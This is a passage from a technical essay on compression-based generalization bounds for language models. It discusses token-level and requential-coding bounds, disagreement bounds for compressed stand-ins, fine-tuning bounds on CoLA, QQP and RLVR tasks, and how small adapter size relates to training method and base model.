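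| GPT-2, rounded, bound in bits | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

The tables and their codes grow quickly as the context gets longer. GPT-2 uses a longer context without a longer code, so its bound reflects more than the frequencies of token pairs. Most of the improvement comes from the first four tokens of context, though, and the remaining thousand or so lower the bound by only 0.3 bits. The SubLoRA model's token-level bound of 10.49 bits is no better than that of a table that predicts each token from the previous one, which is consistent with the text the model generates.

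### What the token-level guarantee leaves out

The token-level bound redraws tokens only in contexts from the training data, but almost every context in a new document is new after the first few words. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on the text. Halfway through a familiar name, a redrawn token will almost always match the original, so a model that memorized the passage does well, but at the start of a sentence many tokens are possible and such a model will usually be wrong. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate the spread of possible next tokens in contexts from Amber. The spread was widest at the start of the 1,024-token contexts but remained considerable to the end, so a model can't achieve a good bound by memorizing alone.

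They also argue that the bounds predict performance on other tasks. For GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they estimated the left side of the inequality, again with tokens redrawn by LLaMA2-7B, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other datasets. However, almost any measure of quality that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy across a few models from one family. The computed bounds worsen with size, from 7.61 bits for the smallest GPT-2 to 10.47 for the one with 774 million parameters.

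In antibody design, a guarantee for known contexts is close to what users need. Biologists start from an existing antibody and ask a model which amino acids to change, so they will use the model on sequences like those in its training data. For models with 94 to 377 million parameters, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds between 1.62 and 2.41 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

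### A bound that uses typical losses

Azuma's inequality multiplies the square root by the full range of the loss, though few tokens come near the worst case. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a token-level bound in which the worst case matters much less. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate it, with losses in nats, as

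$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + C\ln V + (\Sigma + \sqrt{2})\sqrt{C}, \qquad C \approx \frac{L(h)\ln 2}{D}.$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens and $L(h)$ is the code length in bits, so $C$ is the size of the model's description per training token. (The exact formula for $C$ has a tiny extra term for the confidence level, and $R(h)$ is the risk of a smoothed version of the model, again for redrawn tokens.) $\Sigma$ grows with the difference between the loss at individual tokens and the loss expected there under the model's own probabilities. The vocabulary size now multiplies $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$, which makes a large difference when $C$ is small. At $C = 0.01$, the older bound with $\Delta = 18.8$ bits allows a gap of 0.92 nats, while the new one allows 0.25 nats plus $0.1\Sigma$.

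The title refers to compute-optimal training, in which developers use about 20 training tokens for each of the model's $N$ weights. If every weight takes 4 bits, as in the rounding method that Finzi and colleagues used, then $C$ is about 0.14 and, with GPT-2's vocabulary, the gap is at least 2 nats (2.9 bits), whatever the model's size. A larger model can lower the bound by fitting its training data better, but the gap can approach zero only if the code grows more slowly than the number of weights. Finzi and colleagues extrapolated such a trend from an estimate of how much information the weights contain, but that estimate did not correspond to a working code, so it could not support a guarantee.

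### Encoding how to produce the model

The estimate comes from prequential coding, in which the sender transmits the training data instead of the weights. Both sides start from the same random model and use the same training procedure. The sender compresses the first batch with the current model, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it before repeating the process with the next batch. At the end the receiver has the trained model. The code length is the sum of the losses during training. For example, a model of 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens at 5 bits per token would have a code length of 10 billion bits, about three times as much as sending every weight at 32 bits. Most of those bits describe unpredictable details of the text that the model never learned. Finzi and colleagues subtracted the final model's loss on the same data to remove these details, but the result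 is not the length of a message that a receiver could decode.

Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, avoids sending the real data at all. It involves two models. The student is the model to be encoded, and the teacher is a model that trains on real text and stays with the sender. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text from a shared random seed, so the receiver can generate the same list.
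2. The sender uses the teacher to pick one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

The average length of the message is close to $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$, where $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $P_t$ the student's. Suppose the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/2, while the teacher gives them 3/4 and 1/4. Sending a token drawn from the teacher with an ordinary code would take 0.81 bits on average, but the divergence is only 0.19 bits. The divergence is zero where the two models agree, even if the text is highly unpredictable. Each message also has a small overhead, which is negligible for batches of half a million tokens. The total code length is therefore about the sum of the divergences over training,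 and it depends on neither the number of weights nor the randomness of the data.

The code's length is practical to measure, but encoding a large batch is infeasible because finding the right candidate takes on the order of $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ attempts. The bound requires only that the code exists. Qiu and colleagues therefore draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences to calculate the length. The resulting student has the same distribution as one that a receiver could decode. This procedure takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They also show that an actual message would be close to the calculated length, and estimate a deviation of less than 1% for a model with 100 million weights.

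With this code, larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Under compute-optimal training, the code used about one bit per weight, and less as the models grew. On OpenWebText, split into single characters, the bound for 2 billion characters of training data fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give 4.56. Under compute-optimal training, the gap shrank to 0.26 nats at the largest size. Qiu and colleagues tested models of up to a billion weights on another web dataset and report better bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if it did no damage to the model. If the trend continues, the gap will vanish with scale, but this extrapolates from models far smaller than those in current use.

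The code length can only grow during training, even when the model forgets what it learned earlier. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Their experiments all start the student from random weights, but it could instead start from a pretrained base model that the sender and receiver already have. The sum of divergences would then measure what fine-tuning added, without restricting the update to a small subspace.

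In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (October 2026) analyze the estimate that Finzi and colleagues used, calling it the prequential regret. They prove that when a model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. On the image datasets CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the regret's correlation with generalization error was above 0.9. Requiring a near-perfect fit is a serious restriction for language models, because ordinary text is too unpredictable for a model to fit that closely in a single pass.

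### The compressed stand-in

Someone who uses the ordinary GPT-2 gains little from a guarantee for the SubLoRA version, whose loss is 6 bits per token higher. This matters less for LLaMA2, because people do run models with rounded weights, and for requential coding, because the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. But in each case the bound does not cover the original model, which may have memorized its training data in the very details that the compression removed.

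In the decomposition by Negrea and colleagues, the missing part is the difference in population risk between the original $h$ and its substitute $q$. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, limit it by counting how often the two models give different answers. The original can be wrong only where the substitute is wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$R(h) \le R(q) + \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x)\ne q(x)\big].$$

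A compression bound limits the first term. The second depends only on the two models' answers, so it can be estimated from new, unlabeled examples. If the models disagree on 100 of 10,000 such examples, the true rate of disagreement is at most about 1.3% with 99% confidence. The original model can have any architecture and training history.

For two image classifiers with SubLoRA substitutes, the bounds on the error rate were:

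| Data | Substitute's bound | Original's bound | Original's test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.45% | 3.45% | 0.50% |
| CIFAR10 | 20.15% | 35.06% | 5.84% |

These are useful guarantees for unmodified networks, but compression contributed little to the CIFAR10 result. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the CIFAR10 substitute's starting network on half of the training images, and the compressed update hardly improved it. The lowest bounds, 1.79% and 17.36%, came from substitutes trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, without compression.

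The method also works poorly when the original is much better than its substitute, because every example that only the original gets right counts as a disagreement. The bound is therefore at least $2R(q) - R(h)$. A version for other losses uses the average difference in loss instead of the disagreement rate. It requires labels and has the same limitation. With the SubLoRA model as the substitute for the ordinary GPT-2, this version would give a bound of at least $2 \times 10.53 - 4.35 = 16.71$ bits per token, which is worse than guessing. The disagreement method therefore can't extend the first pretraining bounds to the ordinary model.

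Bazinet and colleagues applied their method to two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The substitutes were adapters of about 2 kilobytes, trained partly to imitate the original models' answers on unlabelled reviews. Because training used these reviews, the disagreement term also had to account for the adapter's code length. The loss had a maximum of 0.18. For DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010. If the loss depends on the probability given to the wrong label, as its maximum suggests, a model that always answers 50% would score 0.08, so the GPT-2 bound is weak. However, they report that the corresponding bounds on the error rate were below 50% for both models. The experiment used roughly 2.8 million unlabelled reviews.

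The method gave better results when Bazinet and colleagues compared each model with a rounded version of itself. For the best 4-bit versions of both classifiers, the bound on disagreement was about 2%, so rounding changed the error rate by no more than that. Rounding all weights to 2 bits did serious damage, but the rounding procedure differed from the one used for the LLaMA2 bounds. All these comparisons concern classifiers. Bazinet and colleagues leave text generation to future work and suggest starting from the token-level bound.

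## Bounds for fine-tuned language models

In fine-tuning, the base model is part of the decoder, so only the adapter counts toward the code length. This removes the main difficulty of the pretraining bounds, where a GPT-2 model compressed enough for a good guarantee could not write a sentence. A fine-tuned model keeps most of its base model's language ability even if its adapter is only a few thousand bits long.

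However, the sample is also smaller. OpenWebText has about 8 million documents, whereas a fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand labelled examples, and the permitted code length is proportional to the number of examples.

### GPT-2 on CoLA and QQP

Lotfi and colleagues also compared pretrained and random starting weights on QQP, in the same appendix as the CoLA comparison. They trained all four models using SubLoRA with rank 8 and 30,000 coordinates, for five passes over the data at the same learning rate. The last column of the table follows from the class shares in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*.

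| Dataset | Training examples | Error bound, pretrained start | Error bound, random start | Error of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 363,846 | 35.27% | 71.72% | 36.9% |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 38.89% | 53.42% | 29.5% |

Both bounds for models trained from random weights are vacuous. With pretrained weights, only the QQP bound is lower than the error rate from always giving the most common answer. Researchers normally score CoLA by the Matthews correlation, which corrects for unequal classes. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) notes that always answering "acceptable" gets 69% of CoLA's validation sentences right but has a correlation of zero. CoLA's error bound of 38.89% cannot rule out a correlation that low. A model that erred on 10% of the training sentences would have to be compressed to about 930 bits for its bound to guarantee fewer errors than always answering "acceptable".

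*GLUE* reports that the labels in QQP's test set have a different distribution from those in its training set, so a bound computed from the training pairs does not cover the benchmark's test set.

Pretraining could have improved the bounds by reducing training errors, shortening the adapter's code, or both. Lotfi and colleagues report neither the training errors nor the compressed sizes of these models, so readers cannot separate the two effects. The limit of about 3,700 bits calculated earlier for the pretrained model on CoLA is surprisingly low. The same group's image classifiers took at least 2.6 bits per coordinate. At that rate, the 30,000 coordinates would take 78,000 bits, far too many for any guarantee from 8,551 sentences. Even the more generous formula for models without training errors allows only about 6,100 bits. Either nearly all the coordinates shared one value after rounding,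 or the calculation differed from the one in the rest of the paper.

The random start on QQP suggests the opposite. If that model did no worse than coin flipping on its training pairs, its bound of 71.72% implies a code of at least 49,500 bits. The code for the random start on CoLA can be at most about 7,000 bits, although both models had the same number of coordinates. Five passes over QQP involve 43 times as many examples as five over CoLA, so the coordinates had more opportunity to spread over several levels, but this is a guess without the code sizes. The experiment is good evidence that a pretrained start improves the guarantee, but much weaker evidence of how many bits fine-tuning added.

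### Answers that depend on chance

In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang extended compression bounds to language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Unlike a classifier, which gives a sentence the same label every time, a language model writing out a solution to a mathematics problem usually samples its tokens, so it may solve the problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

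Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, for example 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The quantity to guarantee is the expected reward over new prompts and over the model's own sampling:

$$A(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the model's accuracy, or one minus its error rate, so a useful bound is now a lower limit. The inner average is over every answer the model could write, and there are far too many to enumerate. The probabilities of those answers also change with the hypothesis.

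Zhu and colleagues move the randomness out of the model with the Gumbel-max trick. At each position the model assigns every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell_v$, and ordinary sampling converts the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\ell_v/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how varied the output is. The same probabilities result from adding independent noise to each score and taking the largest total:

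$$y = \arg\max_v\left(\frac{\ell_v}{\tau} + \xi_v\right), \qquad \xi_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v),$$

where each $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose that there are only two tokens, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and that $\tau = 1$. Their scores then differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The less likely token wins only if its noise exceeds the other token's by more than 1.10, and the difference between two such noise values does that exactly a quarter of the time.

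If we draw the noise for every position in advance and collect it in $\xi$, the whole answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, $y = g(x, \xi; h)$. A different model may turn the same noise into a different answer, but the distribution of the noise does not depend on the model, so we can treat the prompts and noise together as the data when we apply the union bound.

### The bound for sampled answers

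Let $m$ be the number of training prompts and $n$ the number of answers sampled for each, and let $\hat{A}(h)$ be the average reward over all $mn$ answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

$$A(h) \ge \hat{A}(h) - \Delta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h) + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, with half of the failure probability each time. The first application compares the training prompts with new prompts and gives the 1 in the bracket. The second compares the sampled answers with the average over all possible answers to the same prompts and gives the $1/\sqrt{n}$. Sampling more answers per prompt can make the second part of the bound arbitrarily small, but reducing the first part requires more prompts or a shorter code.

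Sampling many answers to half a million prompts would take a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues used 4,096 randomly chosen prompts with 64 answers each. As in the GPT-2 pretraining bounds, this subsampling adds a term that does not depend on the code length. The term is 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The published calculation is valid but could be slightly tighter, by at most a point in these experiments. The answers are sampled with fresh noise after the model is fixed, so that step needs no union bound over hypotheses. For each of the 4,096 prompts, the average reward over 64 fresh answers is an independent number between 0 and 1, so one application of Hoeffding's inequality covers both the choice of prompts and the noise, and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term disappears. The prompt part does not need the Gumbel-max trick either, because a model's expected reward on a given prompt is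 already a fixed number.

The theorem also covers multi-turn exchanges, as long as the environment responds predictably. In the database task, for example, the model may query a database up to five times before answering. The database always returns the same result for the same query, so the whole exchange is a function of the prompt, the noise and the model. If the environment is itself random, $\xi$ can include its noise, provided that noise does not depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude live services whose behavior changes between training and use.

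### A large teacher and a small student

The bound's penalty depends only on the final adapter, not on how training found it. Zhu and colleagues use this in a procedure they call Progressive RLVR. They first train a large adapter on the task, with no limit on its size, and then train a tiny one to imitate it. Both adapters are attached to the same frozen base model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters.

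The teacher is an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 64, trained for 200 steps. At each step, it answered 64 prompts eight times each, and the automatic check determined the reward.

The student is a TinyLoRA adapter, which recombines the leading directions of the base model's weight matrices. It has 16 trained numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. It learns by on-policy distillation: the student writes the answers, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token in them, and training reduces the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The teacher thus gives feedback at each token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives one piece of information about an answer of up to 4,096 tokens. The theorem covers the student's accuracy even though the training loss contains no reward.

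The last step rounds the 3,984 numbers to five levels that they all share. Zhu and colleagues encode the result with a variant of arithmetic coding named after Krichevsky and Trofimov. The encoder in the earlier scheme of Lotfi and colleagues first announces how often each level occurs. Here the sender and receiver instead estimate the frequencies as they go along. If level $j$ has occurred $n_j$ times among the first $N$ numbers, and there are $k$ levels, both give it the probability

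$$\frac{n_j + \frac{1}{2}}{N + \frac{k}{2}}$$

for the next number. The first few predictions are poor, which costs about 25 bits in total, but a table of frequencies would cost 48. The five levels themselves take 80 bits. Zhu and colleagues compared ten possible numbers of levels, so another four bits record the choice.

### Four adapters of less than a kilobyte

The four tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL, in which the model translates a question into a database query. The mathematics check compares the final answer with a reference, and the programming check runs unit tests. A general-knowledge answer must match the reference exactly and appear in a prescribed format. A Text-to-SQL query must return the same result as the reference query.

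Zhu and colleagues list each student's compressed size in an appendix. The remaining columns of this table, in percentage points, follow from those sizes and the theorem at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Gap for new prompts | Gap for sampled answers | Gap for using 4,096 prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
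| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The totals match the published result that the bounds lie 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. However, Zhu and colleagues report a gap for new prompts of 7 to 8 points in all three smaller datasets, while the gap calculated from the listed sizes is about 5 points for programming and general knowledge.

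All four adapters fit into a kilobyte. For programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers are at a single level close to zero, so arithmetic coding stores each number in less than one bit on average. Without it, each number would take three bits and each adapter would take 12,036 bits, and the total gap for programming would grow from 7.7 to 12.5 points.

Compression also reduces accuracy, with the students keeping between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy. For the three smaller datasets, distillation and rounding together lost 6 to 11 points, about as much as the bound's statistical gap. For Text-to-SQL, the bound is only 8 points below the teacher's accuracy in total, because the much larger dataset keeps the statistical gap small and the student closely matches its teacher.

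### Comparison with the base model

In each domain, the guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 percentage points higher than the base model's measured accuracy, which is a much stricter baseline than random guessing. If the theorem's assumptions hold, fine-tuning therefore improved the model on new prompts of the same kind.

The largest improvement was on Text-to-SQL, where the base model answered only about 5% of the prompts correctly. The environment accepts an answer only inside a prescribed pair of tags, and training penalized answers that the checker could not read. A model that can write many of the queries can therefore still fail almost every prompt. Learning the tags and the sequence of turns, which take few bits to describe, might account for a good part of the 51-point gain. The improvements reported for the other domains imply base accuracies of about 25% in mathematics, 31% in programming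 and 38% in general knowledge. The limit of 4,096 tokens may have lowered these scores too, since a model that reasons at length can run out of space before it gives its answer. Zhu and colleagues do not separate gains from learning the format or staying within the token limit from gains in reasoning.

$C(h)$ does not include the base model's contribution to the final accuracy. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu and colleagues trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on causal reasoning questions. Reinforcement learning improved the models' strategies and reduced their errors in intermediate calculations, but only when the base model already had enough reasoning ability. When a short adapter has a high guaranteed accuracy, most of that accuracy may therefore come from abilities the base model already had.

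The Text-to-SQL guarantee also depends on what counts as an independent example. The 2.5 million synthetic questions refer to 16,583 databases, an average of 153 questions each. Treating each question as an example is reasonable if users ask new questions about the same collection of databases. If they ask about new databases, each database would have to count as one example, with the reward averaged over its questions, and the gap for new prompts would rise from 3.3 to 41 points.

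### What happens without each step

Zhu and colleagues also trained a TinyLoRA adapter directly on the rewards, without a teacher, which lowered the bound by 15% on average. In mathematics, distillation reached rewards about 10% higher after the same number of steps. Since both methods can produce the same set of adapters, the difference must come from how they search for one. Good adapters of this size exist that reinforcement learning alone did not find in 200 steps, so the code length of a directly trained model may overstate how many bits are needed to reach its level of performance.

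The bound was vacuous at every level of rounding when a rank-1 LoRA adapter replaced TinyLoRA. Zhu, Alur and Kang explain in a blog post about their work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, that the smallest LoRA adapter for a base model of this size is more than 500 times too large to bound the gap at ten points with about 500,000 prompts. They also tried rank-1 LoRA on a smaller base model, Qwen3.5-2B, but the bounds were only slightly above random guessing and below that model's accuracy before fine-tuning. A smaller base model barely shortens the message, because the decoder already contains the base model and the adapter's size depends on the number and widths of the base model's layers.

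The number of levels affected the results as the earlier trade-off between precision and code length would suggest. With one bit per number, all versions lost most of their accuracy. Beyond a certain number of levels, the longer code lowered the bound by more than the better fit raised it.

### Whether the base model had seen the prompts

Zhu and colleagues fixed every part of their decoder before fine-tuning began. The base model would still violate the proof's independence condition if its pretraining data included the same prompts.

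The base model may have seen some of the prompts or their answers before fine-tuning. The Qwen team released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The general-knowledge prompts come partly from public test collections such as MMLU and ARC, which had been available for years, and the mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024. The blog post states that the prior is "chosen independently of the training data", but neither it nor the paper examines whether the base model had seen the prompts or answers.

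If it had, the guarantee could be false. Suppose a base model has memorized the answers to 40% of a dataset, and after fine-tuning it solves half of all other problems of that kind. Its accuracy on the dataset is $40\% + 60\% \times 50\% = 70\%$. With the 10.9-point gap for mathematics, the bound would guarantee 59.1% accuracy on new problems, but the true accuracy is 50%. In this example, memorizing 22% of the dataset would be enough to make the guarantee false. The adapter's size would not reveal the problem, because the memorized answers are in the base model and add nothing to the message. The few thousand bits might then encode how to retrieve stored answers instead of how to solve problems.

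The base model's score of 25% is some evidence against the extreme case, since a model that readily recited the answers to most of the mathematics prompts would have scored higher. This evidence is limited, because fine-tuning might teach the model to present answers that it had already learned but did not give in an acceptable form. Training the base model on a prompt without its answer is also less serious than training it on both, but it still makes the model depend on the sample.

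One could restore the independence by treating the public dataset itself as the population and drawing the training sample from it at random after the base model's release. The base model then does not depend on the draw, even if it was trained on the entire dataset. But the guarantee then covers only the other prompts in that dataset, whose answers the base model may also have memorized.

Setting aside part of a public dataset as a test set has the same weakness. A guarantee about unfamiliar problems would require fine-tuning prompts that are new to the base model, such as prompts written after its training data were collected. Companies with private data may have such prompts. The QQP questions may not have been new to GPT-2, because they came from a public website, though the labels that mark two questions as duplicates are less likely to have appeared in ordinary web text. Lotfi and colleagues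 state the independence condition in their theorem but do not discuss it for the fine-tuning experiment.

### Comparison with a held-out test

A test on held-out prompts gives a much tighter guarantee than the compression bound. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for evaluating a finished model on labelled prompts from another distribution, and it applies equally well to new prompts from the training distribution. Their formula contains no code length because the model is fixed before the test prompts are drawn. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers each, it limits the gap to 2.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 10.9 from the compression bound for the mathematics student.

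The experiments also left plenty of prompts for such a test. The teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps on 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 different prompts, or 5.6% of the mathematics dataset and 1% of the Text-to-SQL dataset. Most of the 4,096 prompts used to measure accuracy must therefore have been new to the adapter. The compression bound can still count all the prompts in the dataset, since it holds for any way of using the sample to choose a model. But much of the guarantee's strength comes from prompts that training never used. If the dataset had consisted only of the 25,600 mathematics prompts, the gap for new prompts would have been 32 points instead of 7.7.

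Compression bounds are weak on small datasets such as CoLA, although they would be more attractive if labelled data were too scarce to set any aside. Holding back 1,000 of CoLA's 8,551 sentences would limit the gap to 3.9 points and leave 7,551 for training.

Another possible advantage is that a compression bound holds for all hypotheses at once, so it remains valid however many models the experimenter compares. A test set becomes less reliable when someone uses it to select the best of many candidates. This effect is small if the candidates were fixed beforehand. For 4,096 prompts, choosing among 1,000 such candidates would widen the gap from 2.4 to 4.0 points. The effect can be larger when people repeatedly adjust a model in response to its test results, but they can avoid this by reserving a final set of prompts for a single use.

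A held-out test is the better choice for someone who only wants to know how accurate a fine-tuned model is. It would give the rank-64 teacher and its student the same 2.4-point margin, although Zhu and colleagues found the teachers' adapters to be, on average, 14,796 times less compressible. The compression bound relates accuracy to the size of the update. For the mathematics student, 7,726 bits beyond the base model were enough to produce its accuracy, which is less than a third of a bit for each prompt that could have influenced its training. An adapter of that size could store the answers to at most a small fraction of those prompts.

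## What the bit count depends on

Zhu, Alur and Kang's mathematics student model is encoded in 7,726 bits. That figure would change with a different training method, base model or coding scheme. Since every measured code length is only an upper limit, a high count may mean that nobody has found a shorter description. One has to vary the training and the coding separately to tell whether the count is due to the behavior itself or to how it was trained and encoded.

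### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Morris and colleagues trained TinyLoRA adapters on GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-7B already tuned to follow instructions. They trained adapters of each size by reinforcement learning and, separately, by imitation. For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO): the model wrote four answers to each problem, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. For imitation, the model learned to predict the dataset's own solutions token by token. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best.

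| Trained numbers | Size at 16 bits each | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 240 bytes | 95% | 84% |

With imitation, the update had to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the accuracy of reinforcement learning.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper gives two baselines for the same model. Its discussion of these results puts the untrained model at 76%, which means training 13 numbers adds 15 points. A table elsewhere in the paper gives 88.2%, taken from another group's measurements, and lists 76.0% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In that table, training 13 numbers on harder problems brings the 7B model to 91.8% on GSM8K, a gain of only 3.6 points. If 88.2% is the right baseline, the small imitation adapters made the model worse. Different prompts or answer formats could explain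 the difference between the baselines.

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the way it separates signal from noise. With four answers per problem and a pass-or-fail reward, each pass over the data supplies at most four useful bits per problem. The rest of the sampled text is unrelated to the reward, and its effects tend to cancel out as the model generates new answers. In imitation, the loss includes the wording and layout of a solution as well as its arithmetic, so the adapter has to use capacity on details that do not affect whether the answer is right.

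This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Three passes over 7,500 problems supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, more than 400 times what 13 numbers can hold, so the limit on reward information does not explain why such a small adapter is enough. The student models in Zhu, Alur and Kang's work were also trained to match a teacher at every token, but on answers the students had generated, and their adapters were tiny. Ordinary imitation may need large updates mainly because the base model would not have generated the solutions it is trained to copy. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their results might change if imitation used the model's own outputs.

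The larger updates do not show that 91% accuracy requires more bits, because reinforcement learning reached it with a 26-byte adapter from a family available to both methods. The extra numbers in the imitation adapters may encode how the dataset's solutions are worded, which is a different behavior from getting the answers right.

### A guarantee from 208 bits

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits take 208 bits. If the sender and receiver have agreed on this format, the message needs no announcement of its length, and the square-root bound with 95% confidence allows a gap of

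$$\sqrt{\frac{208\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 7{,}500}} \approx 0.099.$$

If the model also solved 91% of its training problems, its guaranteed accuracy on new ones would be about 81%. That is above the 76% baseline but below the 88.2% one, so whether the guarantee shows any improvement depends on the baseline.

Larger adapters quickly lose the guarantee on a dataset of this size:

| Adapter | Bits | Gap (percentage points) |
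|---|---|---|
| 13 numbers at 16 bits | 208 | 9.9 |
| 13 numbers at 32 bits | 416 | 13.9 |
| 120 numbers at 16 bits | 1,920 | 29.8 |
| 1,300 numbers at 16 bits | 20,800 | 98.0 |

The adapter with 120 numbers is four points more accurate than the one with 13, but its guarantee is about 16 points weaker. The last row gives the size that imitation would need if its updates had to be 100 times larger, and the bound at that size is vacuous.

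The 208 bits do not include the tuning choices. Picking one of seven learning rates adds 2.8 bits. Even choosing among 1,000 combinations of learning rate, adapter size and sharing pattern would widen the gap only to 10.1 points. A more serious concern is that Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included problems similar to those in GSM8K, as Morris and colleagues note. If the data included GSM8K itself, the guarantee could fail.

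Sixteen bits per number may also not be the best precision. With adapters under a kilobyte on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Morris and colleagues got better accuracy from 32-bit numbers than from 16-bit ones, even at equal total size. But Zhu, Alur and Kang rounded 3,984 numbers to five levels and kept most of the accuracy. The base models and training methods differ, but the comparison suggests that very small adapters benefit more from high precision than larger ones do.

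### How well the search works

A short adapter may exist without gradient-based training finding it. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by replacing GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model of how accuracy depends on the trained numbers and uses it to choose the next values to try. For each random seed, both methods searched the same set of TinyLoRA adapters and generated about the same number of answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they improved the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by these amounts:

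| Trained numbers | Gain with GRPO (points) | Gain with Bayesian optimization (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

The adapters in each row take up the same number of bits at a fixed precision, so the difference comes from the search. GRPO also did worse with two numbers in the adapter than with one, which suggests that the adapter's size was not what limited its performance.

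Bayesian optimization does better than GRPO only at some sizes. With 256 numbers, it scored 4.7 points lower on average for the base and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy that either method reaches with a given number of bits is therefore a lower limit on the best accuracy possible with that many bits.

### What the base model already contains

Larger base models need smaller updates. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of peak performance. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave the 7B model about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, whereas training 16 gave the 3B model 29%. These shares depend on baselines taken from the other group.

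Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge needed for these problems, and that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's style, for instance by making its solutions longer. In their experiments, larger adapters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer answers. If they are right, the adapter can be small because it only has to change how the model uses its knowledge.

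How responsive a base model is depends on more than its size. Qwen2.5 models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama-3 models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni and colleagues saw the same contrast across more model families. GRPO with up to four parameters improved Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points, and Bayesian optimization did about as well. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with 256 parameters gained 16.9 points on MATH-500, more than half of the 28.5 points gained with a LoRA adapter of 81 million parameters.

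The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gained only 2.9 points in their experiments, even with LoRA. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 10 points. The two groups limited training answers to different lengths, 3,072 tokens and 1,024, but the discrepancy again raises the possibility that the gain from a tiny adapter depends partly on how one measures the untrained model.

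The contrast between Qwen and Llama could come from architecture, pretraining in general, or Qwen's exposure to similar problems. It could also come from TinyLoRA, which takes its directions from the base model's weights. Those directions may suit Qwen more than Llama, in which case a different family of small adapters might work better for Llama.

### The behavioral rate

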